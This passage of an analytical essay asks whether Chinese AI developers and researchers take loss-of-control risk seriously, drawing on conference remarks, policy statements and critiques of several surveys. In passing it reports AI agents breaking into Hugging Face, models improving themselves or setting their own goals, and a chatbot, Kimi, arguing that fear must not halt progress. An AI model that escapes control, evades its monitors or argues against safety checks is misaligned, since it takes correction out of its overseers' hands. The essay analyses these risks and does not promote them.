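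Some Chinese scientists said similar things about how far off human-level AI was. 祝叶华 (2017), writing in the magazine 科技导报 about the reaction to Lee's article, quoted the Tsinghua professor Deng Zhidong as saying in 2016 that the singularity was still a very long way off. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called AI a new kind of tool and expected people to keep monitoring its work.

Lee arrived at "hundreds of years" partly because he defined general AI strictly, as self-aware software that can feel emotions and reason across many subjects. But a machine could be dangerous without feelings. He also listed planning and "cross-domain" thinking among AI's weaknesses, but within about six years language models were able to switch between subjects.

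By August 2026 Lee had a much higher opinion of AI. He said it would have the advantage in every field that involves data, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026). His advice was still about work: he told people to move towards fields with little data, open-ended jobs such as plumbing, and above all jobs that depend on human relationships. He didn't mention extinction, but he was promoting a business book at the time, so the omission is weak evidence of his views on it.

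Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, worries about the near-term risks of AI agents. In a May 2025 speech, reported in Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025), he warned that an agent could send an important email by mistake or stop a production line. He proposed using AI models to police other AI models, and his company has built such a model. He also wanted regulators to guarantee safety while leaving enough room for innovation.

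### Do Chinese laboratories want AGI?

If Li means what he says about applications, he would lose little from strict limits on attempts to build superhuman AI. A factory doesn't need superhuman AI to find faulty parts. The conflict between development and caution is much greater for companies trying to build AGI.

Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imagined debate between a believer and a skeptic over whether China was racing towards AGI. The believer could quote Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋) of DeepSeek, who had said "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, had called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said AGI was his company's ultimate goal.

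The skeptic had better evidence about the government. The industry ministry had included AGI in a funding round, but grouped it with the Metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects called for data centres with only 1,024 graphics processors, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. Alibaba planned to spend some $52 billion on computing over three years, the largest such investment by a private Chinese company, but Amazon had spent about $78 billion in 2024 alone.

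ChinaTalk concluded that some founders dreamed of AGI while policymakers mostly wanted practical gains, and warned that this could change. *Mandate of AI*, by afraw, noted that by May 2026 a state fund created to finance the chip industry had become the lead investor in DeepSeek, at a $50 billion valuation. That puts state money behind a founder who wants AGI, although the fund's managers may just have wanted a share of a successful company.

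People can also want AGI without wanting it before anyone has made it safe. Liang doesn't seem to have argued publicly for developing AGI first and making it safe later, and he and his colleagues have warned that agents can be untrustworthy. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that his company was researching "superintelligence and superalignment". Superalignment means keeping a system that is smarter than people in line with what people want. A company can announce such research and do very little of it, however.

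### What the developers discussed in January 2026

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, which had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an English translation that cuts the 40-page Chinese transcript by about half. The speakers came from some of China's strongest AI companies, so the meeting offers a good view of what they talk about among themselves.

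Tang, who spoke first, thought the gap between China and America might be widening, because the best American models are closed and people who compare only open models don't see how far ahead the closed ones are. He then listed what people have and language models still lack: combined senses, long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, and self-awareness. He was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that a language model could become self-aware, and said that AI might one day be conscious. In 2023, some Chinese academics had treated self-awareness as the point at which AI becomes dangerous, but Tang presented it as worth exploring. In the translated parts of his talk, he didn't discuss how to control a self-aware machine.

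Yao Shunyu (not Andrew Yao), who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, talked mainly about markets. He said most consumers barely notice when a model gets smarter, but businesses will pay a lot for the best one. He also thought AI had already begun to improve itself, since Claude had written 95 percent of the code for its own project. People who warn about loss of control regard self-improvement as one of the most dangerous things AI could do. Yao described it as a gradual change and moved on to how anyone would recognise a breakthrough.

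Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology discussed how large models could work with small specialised ones without exposing private data. According to the fuller transcript of the panel in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he also predicted that models would eventually define both an agent's goal and the steps to reach it, which people do at present. Agents would then be "truly intelligent", he said. Zhu Song-Chun has the same ambition, which raises the problem of how to correct a machine that chooses its own goals.

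Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, did raise this problem. He said that models now wait for a person to prompt them, but in future the environment might prompt them and they would decide for themselves what to do. He worried more about such a model doing the wrong thing than saying the wrong thing, and gave the example of one throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared developing models to bringing up a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. But he still called self-learning with real agency "a critical next step" (Geopolitechs).

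Lin Junyang clearly saw the danger and wanted to go ahead anyway. He gave no reason to think developers would instil the right values in time.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a technical talk on how to make models learn more from each piece of text and handle longer documents. Near the end, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's own model. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Kimi's argument was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, so people must not let fear halt progress. This was the clearest statement of the development-first view at the meeting. The argument applies to people who want to abandon AGI for good, but not to those who want developers to learn how to control AGI before they build it, because they are asking only for a delay.

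Zhang Bo closed the meeting and was the only speaker to discuss at length the fear that AI might surpass people. He distinguished three kinds of machine that people might come to treat as independent subjects. The first can act, and such machines already exist and are welcome. The second could bear responsibility, which is technically very hard to achieve. The third could be conscious, and people fear this kind most. He said that people who run companies "may not need to think that far ahead" and can concentrate on the first two kinds, but that they must consider alignment and governance.

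The first half of that advice applies only to worries about conscious machines, so it doesn't excuse companies from worrying about catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face six months later needed only the ability to act, which Zhang Bo thought AI already had. He also doubted that machines should simply copy human values, because people are greedy and deceptive. He thought governing researchers and users mattered more than governing machines.

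### What their silence shows

Such a meeting is weak evidence that Chinese developers don't take loss of control seriously, mainly because nobody asked them about it. Li Guangmi, the moderator, asked the panel how AI companies are specialising, what the next technical breakthrough will be, how to make money from agents, and how likely it is that a Chinese company will lead the world within five years. Asked about chip-making machines, panellists would have talked about the machines whether they were terrified of AI or thought the danger absurd.

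The setting also discouraged bad news. When Li Guangmi asked about China's chances, Lin Junyang called it a dangerous question, because people aren't supposed to be discouraging at such an event. He then put the chance at 20 percent and called that optimistic. Someone who hesitates to say in public that his country will probably come second might be much more reluctant to say that his industry could end in disaster.

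ChinaTalk's shortened translation leaves out Lin Junyang's remarks about dangerous behaviour, so anyone who read only that version would wrongly think that no one on the panel had mentioned the subject.

Chinese AI researchers may also be more generally reticent. afraw asks why they seem to say so little about economics or long-term social risks, and suggests that the American researcher Nathan Lambert would attribute this to humility and smaller egos. On this account, a Chinese engineer may have views about human survival but doesn't think it is an engineer's place to announce them. The meeting is better evidence about priorities, because most of these people chose to talk about capability when they could pick their own subjects. A company that regarded loss of control as urgent would probably have discussed it at least briefly.

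### Too few chips to worry

The developers also have practical reasons to concentrate on products. Lin Junyang estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said that American companies use much of it for research into the next generation of models, while delivering products uses up most of his own team's. Safety research competes for the same chips, since researchers may have to run a model thousands of times in different situations to find out when it misbehaves.

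Lily Ottinger, a ChinaTalk writer who has talked to AI researchers in China, said in the July 2026 discussion *Kimi and Xi* that they intend to make their models "exactly as safe as is required by law" and not think beyond that, because computing power is short. She couldn't tell whether those who talk about safety believe in it or just know that foreign colleagues expect it. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Lin Junyang said about chips. If she is right, AI safety in China depends heavily on what the law requires.

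Companies also have little time. Tang said at AGI-Next that a company might have six months to meet a real need, and that a failed attempt could set it back half a year. A laboratory that spent three of those months on safety tests could lose its customers to a competitor that skipped them.

The state also pushes for development. In August 2025 the government published a plan called AI+, which aims for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Robin Li has written in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI will drive China's future growth. Jiang's *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* describes his article as in line with the AI+ campaign. Executives need licences, contracts and goodwill from the government, so they have good reason to praise its plans whatever they privately think of the risks.

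### The missing "doomers"

In the New York Times article *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026), the reporter Vivian Wang tried to explain why China seemed to have so few people who fear AI. The article begins with Seedance 2.0, a video generator that alarmed Hollywood and delighted many people in China. A survey of 47 countries had found that 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

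Wang offers several explanations. Chinese people encounter AI in useful forms, such as driverless taxis, medical chatbots and shopping assistants, and most of the leading models are free. Companies concentrate on applications because they are competing for users. Many people trust the government to keep AI under control, and some parents let their children use AI toys for that reason. Wang also cites national pride and China's rapid modernisation, during which older people have seen technology transform their lives, mostly for the better.

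She also suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared people who worry about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century. China doesn't allow independent trade unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West.

This account of the public mood is plausible, but it explains less about scientists. Wang quotes a film director, a business school professor, a technology writer and a games developer, but no AI researchers. Most of the fears she discusses concern jobs, deepfakes and copyright. A good experience with a medical chatbot could make a person relaxed about all of these, but it is not evidence about whether a much more capable system would obey its makers.

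The optimism may also partly reflect fear. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* points out that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that their enthusiasm and fear can look the same from outside. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* describes a widespread feeling that China must not miss the next technology, at a time when property prices are falling, consumption is weak and the population is ageing. Someone who rushes to learn a new tool for fear of becoming obsolete may well tell a pollster that they are excited about it.

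This fear deserves some sympathy. China would have less to spend on its old people if it were poorer, and it would be vulnerable in any dispute with the United States if it depended on American AI. These are real drawbacks of caution, and foreigners who ask China to slow down don't have to live with them.

### Xi's warning and the companies' promises

Wang noticed growing official caution and reported that Xi had told Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote in DigiChina's forum that Xi's warning in January had been about future technologies in general. She was probably referring to the same speech.

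At the World AI Conference in July, Xi (2026) said in his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked how humanity should get along with "thinking machines". Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

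Xi was also enthusiastic about development in the same speech. He put open source, innovation and new applications first among his four recommendations, ahead of safety, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He didn't mention extinction, so it would be wrong to count him as an ally of the scientists who warn about it. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment as Western researchers understand it, though by "inherent" risks Xi may have meant flaws in the models themselves.

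Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority while those models lagged, and thought it enough to regulate applications. The leadership began to take more interest as Chinese models approached the frontier, and Lu thinks the timing is significant. She leaves open whether this interest is sincere or a bid for influence abroad. Either way, leaders who sincerely meant to deal with the danger later would have acted in roughly this way.

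Chinese companies have made promises too. In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Google and others. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba among them, signed domestic commitments that included testing models for dangers before release.

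These promises are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies reject the risk. But they are voluntary, and signing them required very little of the companies. If Ottinger is right that laboratories do only what the law requires, the promises may not have changed much.

### How late is too late?

People have dealt with the dangers of many technologies after they caused harm. Cars were on the road for decades before most had seat belts, and engineers learned a great deal from crashes. This worked because each crash hurt only a few people, everyone could see what had happened, and carmakers could still build safer cars afterward. It would also work for many AI failures, including the halted production lines that worry Zhou Hongyi.

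Developing AI first and fixing problems later can't work for a permanent loss of control, because people would no longer be able to correct the system. They have to learn how to control such a system before anyone builds one that could escape for good. A distant date for AGI is therefore a reason to wait only if it is further away than the research will take, with a generous margin for error. Suppose the research takes ten years. If Robin Li's "more than 10 years" meant twelve, AGI would arrive in 2036 and the work could have waited until 2026. If AGI arrives five years earlier, in 2031, the work should have started in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

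The best argument for putting development first is that researchers can't study a machine that doesn't exist, so some development probably has to come before some safety research. Apollo could examine how GLM-5.3 reasons about its own training only because Zhipu had built the model. Earlier work often focused on the wrong methods. In 2021, for example, Huang Tiejun and his co-authors considered whether evolutionary algorithms could give a machine human values, which has little to do with how developers train language models today.

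But this is an argument for building in steps and stopping at each one long enough to understand it. It is a much better argument for Zhou Bowen's proposal that safety should advance as fast as capability than for putting development first.

Companies that trail the leaders have another reason to wait, because they can learn from the problems the leaders run into first. Every Chinese laboratory could learn from OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face, for example, without being embarrassed itself. Waiting was probably reasonable while China was well behind, but it becomes a bad strategy as the gap closes. It never protected against an irreversible failure, since an American system that escaped permanently would also be a problem for China.

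The fear of falling behind also lasts as long as a rival is still developing AI, so a company will have the same reason to put safety off next year as it has today. If Chinese and American companies all reason this way, they may all sincerely intend to deal with the danger later and never do it.

A government could let companies develop freely until tests showed that a model had an ability specified in advance, such as copying itself to outside computers or evading its monitors. It could then require them to prove they could control the model before going further. The thresholds in the Seoul commitments follow this idea. The tests would have to come before release, especially in China, where many leading laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. A company can't take the weights back once other people have downloaded them.

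In July 2026 Aqib Zakaria, another of the newsletter's writers, saw no system in the Chinese government for catching a dangerous model before its release (ChinaTalk). He didn't think regulators tested models for skill at hacking or biology. His colleague Irene Zhang agreed that the written rules didn't require such tests, but suspected that officials were in close contact with the laboratories and had a fair idea of what they would release. If Zakaria is right, a company's own engineers would be the first to learn that a model was dangerous, and the government would depend on them to report the danger just as they were preparing to launch.

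## What do surveys of Chinese researchers show?

Conference remarks about AI depend on whom the organisers invite and what the moderator asks. In a survey, everyone can answer the same question, including researchers who never speak in public. The survey that comes closest to this for AI researchers in China dates from 2021. Later surveys were about a pause in research, or their respondents were students or researchers from all over the world.

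### Before ChatGPT

Zeng Yi, one of the scientists who warn of extinction, ran the 2021 survey with Kang Sun, a researcher at the Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng founded. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, published in 2023, reports the results. Anyone could answer the 13 questions online between May 18 and July 14. The team shared the link through its own feeds and groups of friends on WeChat, China's main messaging app. It received 1,049 questionnaires and threw out 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032.

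About 14 percent of the participants were AI scholars and another 15 percent developed AI technology, so roughly 298 people worked in AI. The rest were other natural scientists (27 percent), scholars in the humanities and social sciences (5 percent) and people in other occupations (38 percent). The sample also included 63 invited experts who held fellowships or similar honours from China's professional societies for AI, computing and automation, or from Huang Tiejun's Beijing Academy of AI.

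In the survey, "strong AI" covered both superintelligence and human-level AI, defined as AI that can do every task people can.

| Statement | All participants who agreed | Participants with academic honours who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69.35% |

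More than two thirds of the participants saw an existential risk, and the experts were no less worried than the others. Some experts explained that people might be unable to restrain such a system, or that it might compete with humans for resources or attack people who didn't share its ideology.

The figure of 72.13 percent is less precise than it looks. It matches 44 people out of 61, so two of the 63 experts probably skipped the question. If those 61 had been a random sample of honoured Chinese AI experts, the 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 61), or about 11 percentage points either way, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 61 to 83 percent. The gap of less than four points between the experts and the whole sample is therefore no evidence that experts worry more.

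A bigger problem is that the sample wasn't random, and a margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random samples. Participants had to come across the link, often through someone who knew Zeng's team, and then care enough about strong AI to answer questions about it. Huang, who had been writing about machines surpassing people since 2015, helped to plan the survey and reach other organisations. People who thought the subject silly would probably have ignored the link. My guess is that this pushed the risk figure up, but enthusiasts for strong AI may also have been keen to answer.

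Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50 percent. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Differences in wording and two years of AI progress explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about existential risk are evidently not typical.

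Zeng and Sun write that people who worked in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk, but they don't give the size of the difference in their text. A majority of the AI group probably still saw one. AI people made up 29 percent of the sample, and 68 percent of all respondents saw a risk. For fewer than half of the AI group to have agreed, about 76 percent of everyone else would have had to agree, a gap of some 26 points. Zeng and Sun mention the difference only briefly, and they would probably have said more about one that large.

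### Dangerous someday or urgent now?

Someone could answer yes to the risk question whether they thought the chance of disaster was 1 percent or 90 percent. The question was also about a machine that didn't exist and that many participants didn't expect soon. Sixty-two of the surveyed experts answered a question about which animal's level an autonomous AI could reach by 2030. Only three said the human level, 13 said a fruit fly at most, and 17 expected no autonomous AI at all by then.

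An expert who expected AI to reach the intelligence of a fruit fly by 2030 could call strong AI an existential risk and still find the warnings premature. Similarly, someone can agree that a large asteroid would threaten humanity without thinking that anyone should worry about asteroids this year.

Many participants didn't regard the risk as a reason to stop, either. The share who saw an existential risk and the share who wanted strong AI developed add up to about 146 percent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 percent of the sample must have held both views, which is about two thirds of the 68 percent who saw an existential risk. These people could put development first in practice and still count among that 68 percent.

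However, participants also raised this fear without the yes-or-no question suggesting it. When asked to describe the risks of strong AI in their own words, their most common worry was that people couldn't control it. They also often mentioned unemployment and inequality.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a larger international survey that asked about importance and urgency separately. It was conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than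 other problems in AI. Zeng and Sun's participants may well have felt the same way, but they couldn't say so in answering the risk question.

### Did the survey find experts against language models?

Fu cited a March 2023 survey from Zeng's centre as evidence of a consensus. It supposedly found that most experts were negative about developing language models. The centre's survey on the pause letter came later, so Fu almost certainly means the strong-AI survey.

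The strong-AI survey doesn't support the claim. It had no question about language models, and people answered it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Also, 77 percent of respondents wanted strong AI developed, which doesn't suggest a negative attitude.

Fu may have been thinking of the written comments, in which some experts doubted that existing science could produce strong AI. One complained that computing still rested on mathematical logic, which couldn't capture the probabilistic character of human society. Others thought too little was known about how human intelligence works. Zeng and Sun conclude that many scholars considered existing methods insufficient. But an unknown number of people expressed these doubts, which were about the methods of 2021, and about 81 percent of the experts thought strong AI was achievable. The statements Hannas and colleagues collected are much better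 evidence of doubts about language models.

Corvino and Li (2024), also in *Survey*, get a different number wrong. They write that around 90 percent of Zeng and Sun's participants believed strong AI would appear only after 2120, but 89 percent is the share who chose any date, from the earliest option to "after 2120". The most popular choice was 2050. About 11 percent of all participants, and 12 percent of those in AI, apparently thought strong AI would never come. The mistake is understandable, because Zeng and Sun's own summary is confusing, but it makes the participants look far more sceptical than they were.

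### The week after the pause letter

Zeng's centre did ask about large models in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*, an anonymous online survey that had collected 566 responses by April 4, 2023, less than a week after the open letter appeared. About 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 percent wanted a six-month pause in all research on large models. About 31 percent opposed a pause, and 30 percent thought one wouldn't work.

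Opposition to a pause was highest among people who worked on large models, at 46 percent. That percentage fits 32 people out of 70, so the margin of error would be about 12 points even with a random sample. They had the most to lose from a pause, but more than a quarter of them supported some kind of pause. Among them, 81 percent wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model that serves the public, compared with 93 percent of other AI researchers.

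Eighty-six percent of the whole sample expected further research on large language models and their use to have a somewhat or very positive effect on society.

A few of the comments are the clearest anonymous examples of risk scepticism in these surveys. Some participants wrote that people overrated large models, that even future AI couldn't have abilities beyond human imagination, and that the concerns were therefore meaningless. Others called the demand for a pause a show. Supporters of a pause wrote about losing control, threats to human existence, and what to do if a large model became conscious. The write-up doesn't include the number of people who made each comment, so it's unclear how common the dismissive view was. The only share it gives for an opinion is 0.15 percent of participants, which would be less than one person.

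A question about a pause is a poor measure of belief in catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone might see a six-month pause as pointless, and Zeng himself doubted that six months was long enough. Someone else might support a pause because they worry about unemployment and never think about extinction.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking

A year later, from April 18 to 20, 2024, Corvino and Li polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. They recruited them through "Treehole", online forums that only current students of each university can use, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each. The survey wasn't limited to students of AI, but many of China's future AI researchers study at these two universities.

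The students sound much more relaxed than Zeng and Sun's participants:

- Asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17 percent gave answers that Corvino and Li count as agreement, and 64 percent disagreed.
- They ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.
- 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm.
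- 43 percent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 35 percent supported one.

The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so their results, 68 percent in 2021 and 17 percent in 2024, don't show that concern in China collapsed. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses a risk, while Corvino and Li asked whether students were worried. Only half of the students thought that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans, and a third thought that it wouldn't. Students who don't expect superintelligence to ever exist have no reason to worry about it, even if it would be dangerous.

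Both figures could come from people with the same opinions. If 68 percent of the students thought strong AI would be an existential risk, half of these expected someone to build it, and half of those who did were worried, then 17 percent of all the students would be worried. I made up the two halves, so this doesn't prove that the students agreed with the earlier participants.

The students' other answers also depended heavily on the question. Although they put AI at the bottom of a list of possible causes of extinction, they put existential risk near the top when Corvino and Li asked them to rank the risks of AI. It got the second-most first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy, and came third in the overall ranking, after misinformation.

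Corvino and Li think the Chinese students are less worried than people in America and Europe. That may be right, but American adults also ranked AI last among similar causes of extinction when the research group Rethink Priorities polled them. Harvard undergraduates seem a closer match for the Chinese students. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), around 40 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But people can agree that governments should prioritize a danger without feeling worried about it, and nobody asked the Chinese students about that statement.

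The students also had to give their WeChat accounts to receive the money, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. Corvino and Li acknowledge that people in authoritarian countries may give acceptable answers instead of honest ones. They think this is most likely for the questions about government regulation, which 85 percent supported, and about cooperation with America. The question about extinction was less political, so students may have answered it more honestly.

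### A professor's impression of Weibo

The most recent evidence about China comes from a single interview in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, which develops still better AI even faster, until the process no longer needs people. Such an explosion matters for loss of control because people might have very little time to notice and correct a problem.

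One participant, a professor from China, said that when they discuss an intelligence explosion on the Chinese social network Weibo, people there "don't think it's possible" and "think it's years ahead". The professor added that Chinese AI companies care about applications and "just want to use AI to make some money".

Field and colleagues take such remarks as a sign of widespread scepticism in Chinese AI research communities, although they call their evidence on international differences speculative. The evidence is even weaker than that, because anyone can post on Weibo and the people who replied to the professor may not have been researchers. The professor also conflated believing that something is years away with believing that it is impossible. And the comment about companies concerns what they want, not what their engineers think could happen.

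The professor didn't share this disbelief, either. Elsewhere in the study, the professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". The professor also feared that self-improving AI would make researchers irrelevant.

The other interviews suggest that the divide may have little to do with China. Participants described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. Researchers at the leading American companies said they discussed self-improving AI regularly and that their bosses encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one participant said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is typical of academics, Chinese professors who dismiss the idea may be behaving like professors elsewhere.

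The sample is also clearly slanted. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to talk. Field's team found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through other participants, so it isn't surprising that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

### Are researchers elsewhere more worried?

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers worldwide appear to contradict each other on whether researchers in China doubt extinction and loss-of-control risk more than those elsewhere.

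*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk. This is the University College London survey that Science and Technology Daily cited in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), the researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length had come out.

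Respondents could name only one main worry, so the 97 percent who didn't name extinction may still think it is possible and important. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists all the worries from 3,718 answers. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, but it would be absurd to conclude that almost nine in ten AI researchers don't care whether criminals misuse AI.

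The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Existential risk got 3.4 percent, alignment and control 4 percent, advanced AI 2 percent and human disempowerment 1 percent. Together these come to at most about 10 percent, since the team put some answers under more than one heading. That total is close to the figure for malicious use. Only 1.4 percent said nothing about AI worried them.

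In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues instead asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, wording the question three ways. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher could think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already here. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86 percent of those asked about misinformation thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than half also said that other people's concerns about future AI are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A scientist can therefore dismiss popular fears of AI and still privately think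 the chance of extinction is disturbingly high. The same may be true of some Chinese scientists who complain about hype.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey was speculative and may have been biased towards alarm. The speculation is unavoidable, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts may be poor forecasters. They have a fairly good answer to the charge of bias. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part, but the invitation described the topic vaguely and offered $50, which would attract people with no special interest in AI catastrophe. Only about 10 percent of participants said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Zeng's surveys had no comparable safeguard against self-selection.

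### Can anyone pick out the Chinese answers?

It is hard to isolate Chinese researchers' answers in either international survey. Karanam's list combines answers from more than 90 countries. Grace and colleagues compared regions and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than everyone else did.

This conflicts with Zeng and Sun's suggestion that Chinese scholars might expect strong AI later than foreigners do, but neither survey settles the question. "Asia" also includes India, Japan, South Korea and other countries, and Zeng and Sun were comparing answers to their own multiple-choice question with a foreign survey that asked it differently. Wording makes a big difference to such forecasts. In the 2023 survey, people who chose probabilities for given years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while people who chose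 years for given probabilities put it 17 years away.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) do report results for China separately from the rest of Asia in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at two top machine learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. They asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers with a first degree from China rated making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values at 2.53 on average, compared with 2.19 for those with an American degree.

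So the Chinese graduates, if anything, cared more about alignment, but the difference could be due to chance. It was 0.34, with a margin of error of about 0.35, and the two groups had only 23 and 31 people. The survey also covered 13 issues, which makes a chance difference on at least one of them more likely. The two averages were almost identical for preventing critical failures, such as an AI system causing a power cut that lasts for days.

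Chinese graduates also rated themselves less familiar with AI safety research, averaging 1.98 out of 4, compared with 2.48 for the American graduates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The Chinese graduates' ratings for alignment don't show the lower concern that this finding might suggest. It is also unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

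Trust in AI developers may also influence how researchers judge the risk. Zhang and colleagues asked how far respondents trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, Chinese graduates gave Chinese technology companies an average of 1.29, compared with 0.46 from American graduates. Chinese graduates also trusted Western companies more than American graduates did, at 1.56 compared with 1.16. Two researchers who agree about what a powerful AI could do may still disagree about the danger if one trusts its developers more.

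These results are seriously limited as evidence about China. About 39 percent of all respondents had a first degree from Asia, but only 12 percent worked there. So few did research in China that Zhang and colleagues left them out of a comparison of trust in the American and Chinese militaries. The "Chinese" answers therefore come largely from emigrants, who work under different governments and read different news from researchers in China.

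### What public polls can't tell

Polls of the general public have far larger and better samples, but they usually don't cover extinction or loss of control. In the 2022 Ipsos poll that Corvino and Li cite, 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. That result doesn't show how many Chinese people, let alone Chinese scientists, reject the risk of extinction.

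Researchers can be optimistic on balance and still take extinction risk seriously. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68 percent of respondents thought machines that outperform people at everything were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### A survey that could settle it

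None of these surveys asked a random sample of AI researchers working in China about extinction or loss of control. The closest ones are also old. Zeng and Sun's participants had never used ChatGPT. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Three years later, Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though with a mathematician guiding it. Opinions in China may have changed a lot since these surveys, perhaps toward alarm, but the surveys can't measure that change.

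A better survey wouldn't be especially hard to run. Researchers could list everyone at a Chinese institution who had recently published at a leading AI conference, choose names at random, and promise anonymity without asking for a WeChat account. They could write the questions in Chinese, define 通用人工智能 clearly, and ask separately whether superhuman AI is possible, when it might arrive, how likely it would be to escape human control, and how much work on that problem should happen now. About 385 answers would bring the margin of error down to 5 points. If 15 percent of people replied, as in the 2023 survey, that would take roughly 2,600 invitations. The team would still have to check whether people who didn't reply differed from those who did, and an organiser less closely associated with the warnings than Zeng might get more replies from people who reject them.

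## Do the scientists who warn speak for the wider community?

Yao and Zeng might speak for China's AI researchers in any of three senses, and each could be true without the others. They might share the opinion of most researchers. They might have influence over institutions and policy, whether or not their colleagues agree with them. Or they might worry about the problems that researchers spend their time on.

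### Do most researchers agree?

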